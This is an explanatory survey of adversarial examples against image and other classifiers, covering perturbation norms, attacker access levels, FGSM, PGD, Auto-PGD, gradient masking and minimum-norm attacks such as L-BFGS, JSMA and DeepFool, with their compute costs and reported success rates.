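# The cost and effectiveness of generating adversarial examples across different classifiers

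## What adversarial examples are and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a software file, to one of a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon with high confidence once a pattern of noise too faint to notice is added.

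Adversarial examples are older than the current generation of neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two studies of linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently found an effective way to make them using gradients, and Szegedy's group coined the term. How much effort an attacker needs to make one, and how often the attempt works, depend on the classifier, on how much of it the attacker can see, and on how large a change still counts as slight.

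### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. We call this list x and the image's true label y. A neural network turns x into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest probability. For example, if the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, softmax gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the prediction is cat.

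The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.42 if the picture does show a cat. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y), which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. One forward pass through the network computes the logits and the loss, and one backward pass computes the whole gradient, however many pixels there are.

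Six kinds of classifier recur in the evidence. Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A decision tree runs the input through a chain of yes-or-no tests on single features. The nearest-neighbours method stores its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among the closest ones. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50 or VGG-16, slides small learned filters across an image in successive layers. A vision transformer, such as ViT or Swin, cuts the image into patches and learns how much weight to give every other patch when processing each one.

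Wiyatno and colleagues list published attacks on logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours as well as neural networks, but the same attack will not work on all of them. A decision tree's output stays constant as a pixel changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker cannot use it to choose how to change the image.

### The size of a perturbation

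An attack adds a perturbation δ to an input x to produce x′ = x + δ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count x′ as an adversarial example if the classifier mislabels it and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation limit. They add that many papers also require the classifier to label x correctly, while some accept any x′ that it labels differently from x. Under the second rule, an attack may count as successful even if it corrects the classifier's original mistake.

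Distance is usually measured with one of four norms. For example, adding the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04) to a grey image of three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), gives x′ = (0.53, 0.20, 0.76).

| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 |
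| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.04 |

Even ℓ0, the simplest of these measures, needs a counting convention. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a colour pixel once if any of its three channels differs, whereas other attacks count each channel separately.

Under ℓ∞, papers often write ε as a fraction of 255, the top of the usual brightness scale, so an ε of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps. Values of ε can't be compared directly across norms. For example, a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 (about 0.031) produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12.

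Researchers don't claim that these norms capture what people notice. Carlini and colleagues call the setting "highly limited" and point out that in malware detection the perturbation need not be small as long as the program remains harmful. They defend the norms because a norm defines the problem exactly, and because a classifier that fails against small norm-limited changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

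### Two problems for the attacker

There are two ways to turn "a small change that causes an error" into mathematics, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, set them side by side. In a fixed-limit attack the attacker chooses ε in advance and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

In a minimum-norm attack the attacker insists on an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes one:

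minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the predicted label of x + δ not being y.

In both, x + δ must remain a legal image, with every value between 0 and 1.

A high loss is only a proxy for an error. If the three-pixel perturbation above raised the cat's loss from 0.42 to 0.60, the probability of cat would fall from 0.66 to 0.55, and the label would still be cat. A fixed-limit attack can therefore maximize the loss within its limit without causing an error. The minimum-norm problem avoids this difficulty, but the attacker has to balance causing an error against keeping the change small.

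Either problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so practical attacks are approximations, which affects how to interpret all the results that follow. If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.05, the true minimum is at most 0.05. If it finds none, we can't tell from that alone whether the classifier is robust or the attack is weak.

Both problems have an untargeted form, in which any wrong label will do, and a targeted form, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest. An untargeted attack can also succeed by causing a fairly minor error. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has separate labels for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and an attack that swaps one for the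 other counts as a full success.

Fixed-limit attacks are also the basis of the main defence, adversarial training. This means attacking a classifier during training and adding the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to its training data. It makes the classifier harder to fool but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### What the attacker can see

How much work it takes to attack a classifier depends on the attacker's access to it. Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs, receives the model's probabilities, and can estimate a gradient from them by trial. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the final label, which most small changes to the input leave unchanged. In a transfer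 attack, the attacker works on a surrogate, a different model they have full access to, and hopes that the result also fools the target.

The last three are black-box attacks. NIST adds a gray-box category for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

In the transfer setting of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends zero queries to the target while making the adversarial examples, but this count leaves out the work of obtaining a surrogate model. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker has the target's training data. NIST describes methods that train the surrogate on the target's answers, which uses up queries before the attack itself begins.

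Researchers assume white-box access because it comes closest to the worst case, although it is the least realistic assumption for many deployed systems. It does not guarantee the worst case, because some defences distort the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. A gradient-based attack then fails, while an attack that uses only queries may succeed.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, but papers differ on which inputs they count as attacked. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 600 of those 800, while the other 200 images stay wrong. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified images, which gives 600/800, or 75%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks,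 divides by all the images and counts those that were wrong from the start as successes with a perturbation of size zero, which gives 800/1,000, or 80%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues also divide by all the images, because a misclassified image still has to reach the chosen class.

Robust accuracy is a less ambiguous measure. It is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack within ε, which is 20% in the example. Real attacks miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

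Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which they were measured. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with a standard iterative attack, using ten steps and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50. The same images fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and the vision transformer ViT 7.5%. The denominator for these rates is all the adversarial examples, so an image that a target would have misclassified without an attack also counts as a success.

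An attack's success depends on the limit ε as well as the classifier. If ε is large enough, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, which would guarantee success but make it meaningless. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack may do well at one ε and badly at another. Plotting robust accuracy against ε, as Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019, addresses this problem. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as ε grows. A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve in one run, because it finds a distance for each image and the evaluator can then count how many distances exceed each ε. A fixed-limit attack has to be run separately at several limits.

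These curves can cross, so the classifier that is more robust at a small ε may be less robust at a larger one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this changes published rankings by varying ε from the reference value used by RobustBench, a public league table of defended models. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 17 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places under ℓ∞. One classifier can therefore be called harder to attack than another only at the ε and in the norm tested, unless one curve lies above the other throughout.

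Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Two classifiers may both fall to zero robust accuracy, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. The second is no safer against an attacker willing to run 100 steps, but it takes more work to break.

### Measuring cost

The natural unit for measuring the compute a white-box attack uses is the pass, one forward or backward computation through the model. Each step of an ordinary iterative attack takes one forward and one backward pass. In *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) estimate that the usual 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as a single prediction. They also estimate that adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes around ten times as much compute as normal training, since the defender must make new adversarial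 examples at every training step.

Many papers count steps instead, although attacks with the same step count can require different amounts of computing. Some attacks restart several times from different random points, some repeat the whole search to tune an internal constant, and some implementations make two backward passes per step where one would do. Wang and colleagues give every untargeted attack in their comparison ten steps, but one method, variance tuning, averages the gradient over sampled points around the current image. With N sampled points, ten steps take 10 × (N + 1) gradients instead of 10. Adding variance tuning to a momentum-based attack raised success on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%. Some of that gain may come from the method and some from the additional computing, and a comparison at equal step counts cannot separate the two.

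Attacks that make the same number of passes through a model can take very different amounts of time. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues ran two closely related ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 models, each with about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes. The two implementations, which came from different software libraries, took 692 and 282 seconds. Running time also depends on the hardware and the number of images processed at once, so it is more reliable for comparing attacks within a study than across studies.

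For black-box attacks, the unit is the query, which is one input submitted to a classifier whose internals the attacker cannot see. *AttackBench* and *Adversarial Frontiers* instead use "query" for a forward or backward pass through a model that is fully open to the attacker. A budget of 2,000 queries in *AttackBench* amounts to about 1,000 gradient steps, so it isn't comparable to 2,000 requests to a black-box classifier, which would return no gradients.

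A query that the system flags is far worse for the attacker than one it lets through. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that a content filter or an intrusion detector may respond to a flagged input with a rate limit, a block or a human review. Stealthier attacks have reduced the number of flagged queries to a few hundred, which is still more than enough to alert a defender.

Researchers can compare computing time and query fees in money, though prices change quickly. Expert labour is the hardest expense to record and seldom appears in results tables. Carlini and colleagues hold that evaluators learn very little about a new defence by running existing attacks with default settings. Someone has to work out why those attacks fail and then adapt them or design a new one, and the pass count of the successful attack doesn't include that work.

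## One-step and iterative attacks within a fixed perturbation limit

The serious fixed-limit attack that needs the least computation uses a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Most stronger fixed-limit attacks repeat its step many times with corrections.

### The fast gradient sign method

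Close to an input x, the loss changes roughly in proportion to the perturbation:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the gradient ∇ₓL(x, y) and n is the number of input values. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can treat each term separately. The best choice is to move every value the full distance ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This gives

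x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

after which the attacker cuts any illegal value back to the range from 0 to 1. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass. A further forward pass tells the attacker whether the label has changed.

For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact. Suppose a classifier has three inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5), gives an example a score of 0.9, and predicts the positive class whenever the score is above zero. Lowering the first and third inputs by ε and raising the second by ε reduces the score by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε. The prediction flips once 3.5ε exceeds 0.9, which requires an ℓ∞ change of about 0.26. An attacker who could change only the first input would have to lower it by 0.45, and raising all three inputs by 0.26 would increase the score to 1.29.

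A change of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large, but this example has only three inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if n weights have an average magnitude of m, the attacker can move the score by εmn. This total grows with the number of inputs, while ε, the largest change allowed to any one input, stays the same. With 300 inputs whose weights have the same average size as these three, a score of 0.9 needs a change of only 0.0026 per input, which is less than one brightness step out of 255.

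Classifiers with more inputs usually have smaller weights, which partly offsets the larger score shift that more inputs allow. If all n weights have magnitude m, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about εm√n. Changes of the same size whose signs match the weights shift it by εmn, which is √n times as much regardless of how small the weights are. For a colour image with 150,528 values, that is a factor of about 388.

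Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this explanation, reporting that networks are significantly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM can still work on such a network because it only needs enough of the gradient's signs to stay correct over a distance of ε.

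The 2014 paper tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. At an ε of 0.25, the error rate of a logistic regression model separating 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, a type of neural network common at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Changes of this size are clearly visible, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error at an ε of 0.1, measured on rescaled pixel values, so this limit isn't comparable with one on the usual 0-to-1 scale. The panda image misclassified as a gibbon also came from this paper, which used GoogLeNet and an ε of 0.007 for that example.

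FGSM did less well on ImageNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an error rate of 63% to 69% on an undefended Inception v3 for every ε between 2/255 and 32/255. This includes the images the network gets wrong without any alteration, which are about 22% of the total. Increasing ε sixteenfold made almost no difference to the error rate because the direction FGSM follows is accurate only near the original image, and a longer step moves the image further from that region.

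### Iterative attacks and projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and compute a new gradient after each one. The same three researchers had introduced this as the basic iterative method a few months earlier, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Starting from x₀ = x, each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and the clip operation returns every value to within ε of its original and to the legal range. They set α to one brightness step and ran 10 steps at an ε of 8/255 and 20 steps at 16/255. That was enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range, and cheap enough to run on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

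The same study also tested a variant that moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. At a limit of 16/255, the undefended Inception v3 kept 25.9% accuracy under the basic method and 0.7% under the variant, with the same number of steps. A single step towards the least likely class left accuracy at 29.5%. Iteration therefore helped far more with the variant's loss than with the basic method's, for practically the same amount of computation.

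Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a close variant of this method the standard test. They called it projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker increases the loss rather than decreasing it.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
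4. Project the result back into the allowed set. Under ℓ∞ this is the clip operation above. Under ℓ2, the attacker shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out.

A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any run does. Within a run, if a pixel starts at 0.50, with an ε of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02, two upward steps would bring it to 0.54, and projection returns it to 0.53. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers it to 0.51.

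PGD can appear weaker than FGSM if its step size is too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which studies cybersecurity classifiers for tabular data, traces an earlier result of this kind to a step size of 0.01. Ten such steps can move a feature by at most 0.10, while FGSM reaches the limit of 0.30 in one step. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was the stronger attack.

Each step takes two passes, so 10 steps take 20 passes, 40 take 80 and 1,000 take 2,000. Restarts multiply these numbers. Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST experiment shows how the extra passes affected the attack's success. The target was a network they had adversarially trained with 40-step PGD, and ε was 0.3.

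| Attack | Passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 4,000 | 89.3% |

These are maximum pass counts, and an attacker who stops at the first error uses fewer passes on the images that are misclassified. Two thousand times as many passes lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. The accuracy of a similar network without adversarial training fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On this evidence, how a classifier is trained affects its accuracy under attack much more than how much computation the attacker uses. The CIFAR-10 results, at an ε of 8/255, show the same pattern with lower accuracy. The adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

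To check whether PGD was missing points with higher loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They had observed this on only a few networks, and they said it did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

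Later experiments suggest that restarts can find errors that extra steps miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, using up to 200,000 passes per image, and measured 52.9% accuracy on a subset of 1,000 images.

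Few papers use anywhere near that much computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε with three restarts, or 120 passes. The "PGD-10" test in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) uses ten steps with five restarts at each of two step sizes, plus one FGSM step, for a total of 202 passes. In other papers, "PGD-10" can mean a single run of 20 passes. One restart and five ranked 20 image encoders in almost the same order, so the difference may matter little for ranking models.

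### Auto-PGD and the choice of loss

PGD users must choose a step size, and the best one varies by classifier. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version in which the user sets only the number of steps.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range. It adds momentum by combining 75% of each new projected step with 25% of the previous movement, then projects the result again. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm either halves the step size or keeps it. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps, and each later gap is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

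The step size is halved in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. It therefore ranges widely at first and later refines a promising point. These changes add no passes, so 100 steps still take 200 passes.

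Croce and Hein also changed the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is a sum over classes in which each class is weighted by its probability, except the correct class, which is weighted by its probability minus 1. When the network is almost certain of the correct label, all these weights are close to zero, and single-precision arithmetic may round them to exactly zero. The attack uses the sign of the gradient to choose its step, so a zero gradient leaves the input unchanged.

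The network from the previous section, with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, shows how little this has to do with robustness. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of cat rounds to 1 and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest).

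For the cat this is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1), or about −0.53, both before and after the multiplication. The value is positive exactly when another class scores higher than the correct one.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, all with 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. The average gains were modest. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step version. With DLR, the averages were 48.53% and 50.47%. Changing the loss therefore lowered average robust accuracy more than automating the step size did. A few models with very large gaps between the two losses may account for much of this difference, since the losses gave fairly similar results on most models.

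Auto-PGD is still in use, for example in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, includes two versions of it. The figures in the original papers date from 2014 to 2020 and concern the networks of those years, and most come from the people who proposed the attack. A test by an attack's inventor can prove that a particular classifier is vulnerable, because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the classifier on it, but it can't settle how the new attack ranks against its rivals, because the inventor chose the models, the limit and how carefully to tune the older attacks.

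Testing one's own defence is harder, because a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence works. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD, with a targeted form of the DLR loss, on 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 45 of them.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within ε but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The classifier then looks robust to anyone who tests it only with an attack that takes little compute.

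Training on FGSM-style examples can accidentally produce gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on one-step examples, and at a perturbation limit of 16/255 it kept 73.9% accuracy against a one-step attack. Against the iterative least-likely-class attack it kept 1.5%, barely more than the undefended network's 0.7%. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can lower the loss on one-step examples either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. On the adversarially trained network, a one-step attack raised the loss only 7% as much as an iterative attack did, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3.

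The fix was almost free. Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step away from the image first and then computed a single gradient. On 10,000 ImageNet images, this raised the masked network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps, at twice the cost, reached only 58.3%, so for this network a random first move was better than one along the gradient. Examples made on a different, undefended network caused 36.3% error, again more than the one-step attack managed with full access to the target. (Kurakin and colleagues had found that one-step examples carry over between networks more readily than iterative ones.)

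The problem persists because one-step training is an attractive way to avoid the heavy computation of multi-step adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass over the training data. The network still resisted FGSM, so the training figures looked normal. According to *SORA* (2026), random starts during training can prevent this collapse, but they don't always work. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples with a random first step, and it kept only 18.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

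Masking can also make a network look robust under a standard iterative attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version, and reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released model and found that increasing the attack from the default 20 steps to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack at 16/255 left 0.6% accuracy and reached the chosen class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from other models, which they had not released, so the 27.9% and 0.6% figures don't describe the same network.

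Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two related methods that need less computation, along with ordinary adversarial training, on 1,000 MNIST images at an ε of 0.3. In the table, small steps are 0.01 long and large steps are about 0.2.

| Training method | 40 small steps (80 passes) | 200 large steps (400 passes) | 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts (4 million passes) |
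|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Logit squeezing appears to give partial protection in the first column but almost none in the last, while adversarial training loses only about seven points. The middle column changes both the number and the size of the steps, so their effects can't be separated. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. Masking had therefore greatly increased the computation PGD needed to attack these networks, without making them robust. A single run of SPSA, a gradient-free attack, still left logit squeezing at 54.1%, so switching to another kind of attack does not always expose the problem.

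An attack sometimes needs a different loss or rescaled logits rather than more computation. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had such large logits that almost every gradient entry was rounded to zero. It kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, close to its ordinary accuracy of 81.30%, but only 44.50% with the DLR loss and five restarts. The restarts may have helped a little, but in a separate test, dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary 100-step PGD far more effective without extra computation. Another network's accuracy fell from 89.48% to 0.49%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) identifies the same rounding problem in networks that read voting marks and solves it with a modified DLR loss, since the standard formula needs a third logit, which a two-class classifier doesn't have.

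Some defences leave no usable gradient under any loss. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six completely and one partially, using three techniques:

- **Non-differentiable steps.** If a defence cleans up the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, the attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass and a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.
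- **Randomness.** If the defence alters each input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step, which turns a 100-step attack from 200 passes into 4,000.
- **Very deep computation.** If the defence runs a long optimisation on the input, gradients through it can explode or vanish. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of another variable, chosen so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

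Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. Three suggest masking by comparing attacks: one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The other two are that attack success stays below 100% even without a limit on the perturbation, and that it fails to rise as ε grows.

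These signs are useful but not conclusive. The undefended Inception v3 shows the last one under FGSM because a single step overshoots. Conversely, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences based on random noise can pass all five checks even when their apparent robustness comes from masking. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and advise evaluators to work out what each one means for the defence they are testing.

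## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

Finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error is harder than finding any error within a fixed limit. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that an attacker can enforce a size limit by projecting any point outside it back inside, but there is no simple projection onto the set of images that a network mislabels. Four classic attacks, published between 2013 and 2016, work around this problem in different ways and take from a few dozen to several hundred thousand passes per image.

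### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned the requirement into a penalty. To push an image x towards a target class t, the attacker solves

minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖₂² + L(x′, t), with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

The first term grows as the image moves away from the original. The second is the cross-entropy loss for the target class, which falls as the network assigns that class a higher probability. The constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its label, but if c is too small, the label changes with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly, adjusting c after each result.

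L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from the last few gradients, which allows better steps than plain gradient descent. One version keeps every variable within given bounds. Each evaluation takes one forward and one backward pass, so trying 10 values of c with 100 evaluations each would take 2,000 passes. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the L-BFGS attack found adversarial examples reliably but took too much computation to run inside a training loop.

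### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, tried to change as few pixels as possible, which makes theirs an ℓ0 attack. It takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of how fast each of the network's outputs changes with each input. For a network that reads MNIST digits, the table has 10 rows and 784 columns. The attacker uses it to score pairs of pixels:

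1. Add up how fast the target class's output rises as the two pixels get brighter. Call this α.
2. Add up how fast all the other outputs together rise. Call this β.
3. Keep only pairs for which α is positive and β is negative, and pick the pair with the largest −αβ.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness, remove them from the search and start again.

The search stops when the network outputs the target class or the attacker reaches a cap on changed pixels. Papernot and colleagues used pairs of pixels because very few single pixels pass the test in step 3. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a combined derivative of 0.1 for the other classes, and it fails because the combined derivative is positive. Another pixel has values of −0.5 and −6, and it fails because the target derivative is negative. Adding the two pixels' derivatives gives α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair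 passes with a score of 26.55.

Papernot and colleagues ran the attack against a LeNet convolutional network on 30,000 MNIST images, targeting all nine wrong classes for each, for 270,000 attempts in total. The attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels and succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. The successful examples changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784, and each took less than a second to generate on a machine with a graphics processor. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Fully brightened pixels are visible, but they found that people still classified about 90% of the altered digits correctly when at most 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of the originals.

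Changing 32 pixels takes 16 rounds. Each round needs one forward and two backward passes, since α and β each come from the gradient of a single output or sum of outputs, so the average attack needs about 50 passes. Scoring pairs of pixels takes most of the computation. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs to score in the first round, and the count grows with the square of the number of pixels. For a 299 by 299 colour image, Carlini and Wagner put the search at about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations per round. They could not run the attack on ImageNet, and its success rate dropped sharply when it did not search over pairs. The attack is also greedy, because it never undoes a change to a pixel. On Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST network, it changed 45 or 56 pixels on average, depending on the version, while their ℓ0 attack changed 16.

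### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact answer. Take a two-class linear classifier with the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Of all perturbations with ℓ2 length d, the one that points directly against the weights lowers the score most, by d‖w‖₂. A positive score therefore reaches zero when d‖w‖₂ = f(x), which gives

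distance = f(x) / ‖w‖₂ and δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

The three-input classifier from the previous section had weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a score of 0.9. Its weight vector has length √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 2.29, so the boundary is 0.9/2.29, or about 0.39, away. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches it is (−0.34, 0.17, −0.09), which changes each input in proportion to its weight. The FGSM perturbation for the same classifier changed every input by 0.26, which is the smallest possible in the ℓ∞ norm, but it has a larger ℓ2 length of 0.45. An attacker can calculate the 0.26 by dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights, 3.5, instead of their Euclidean length.

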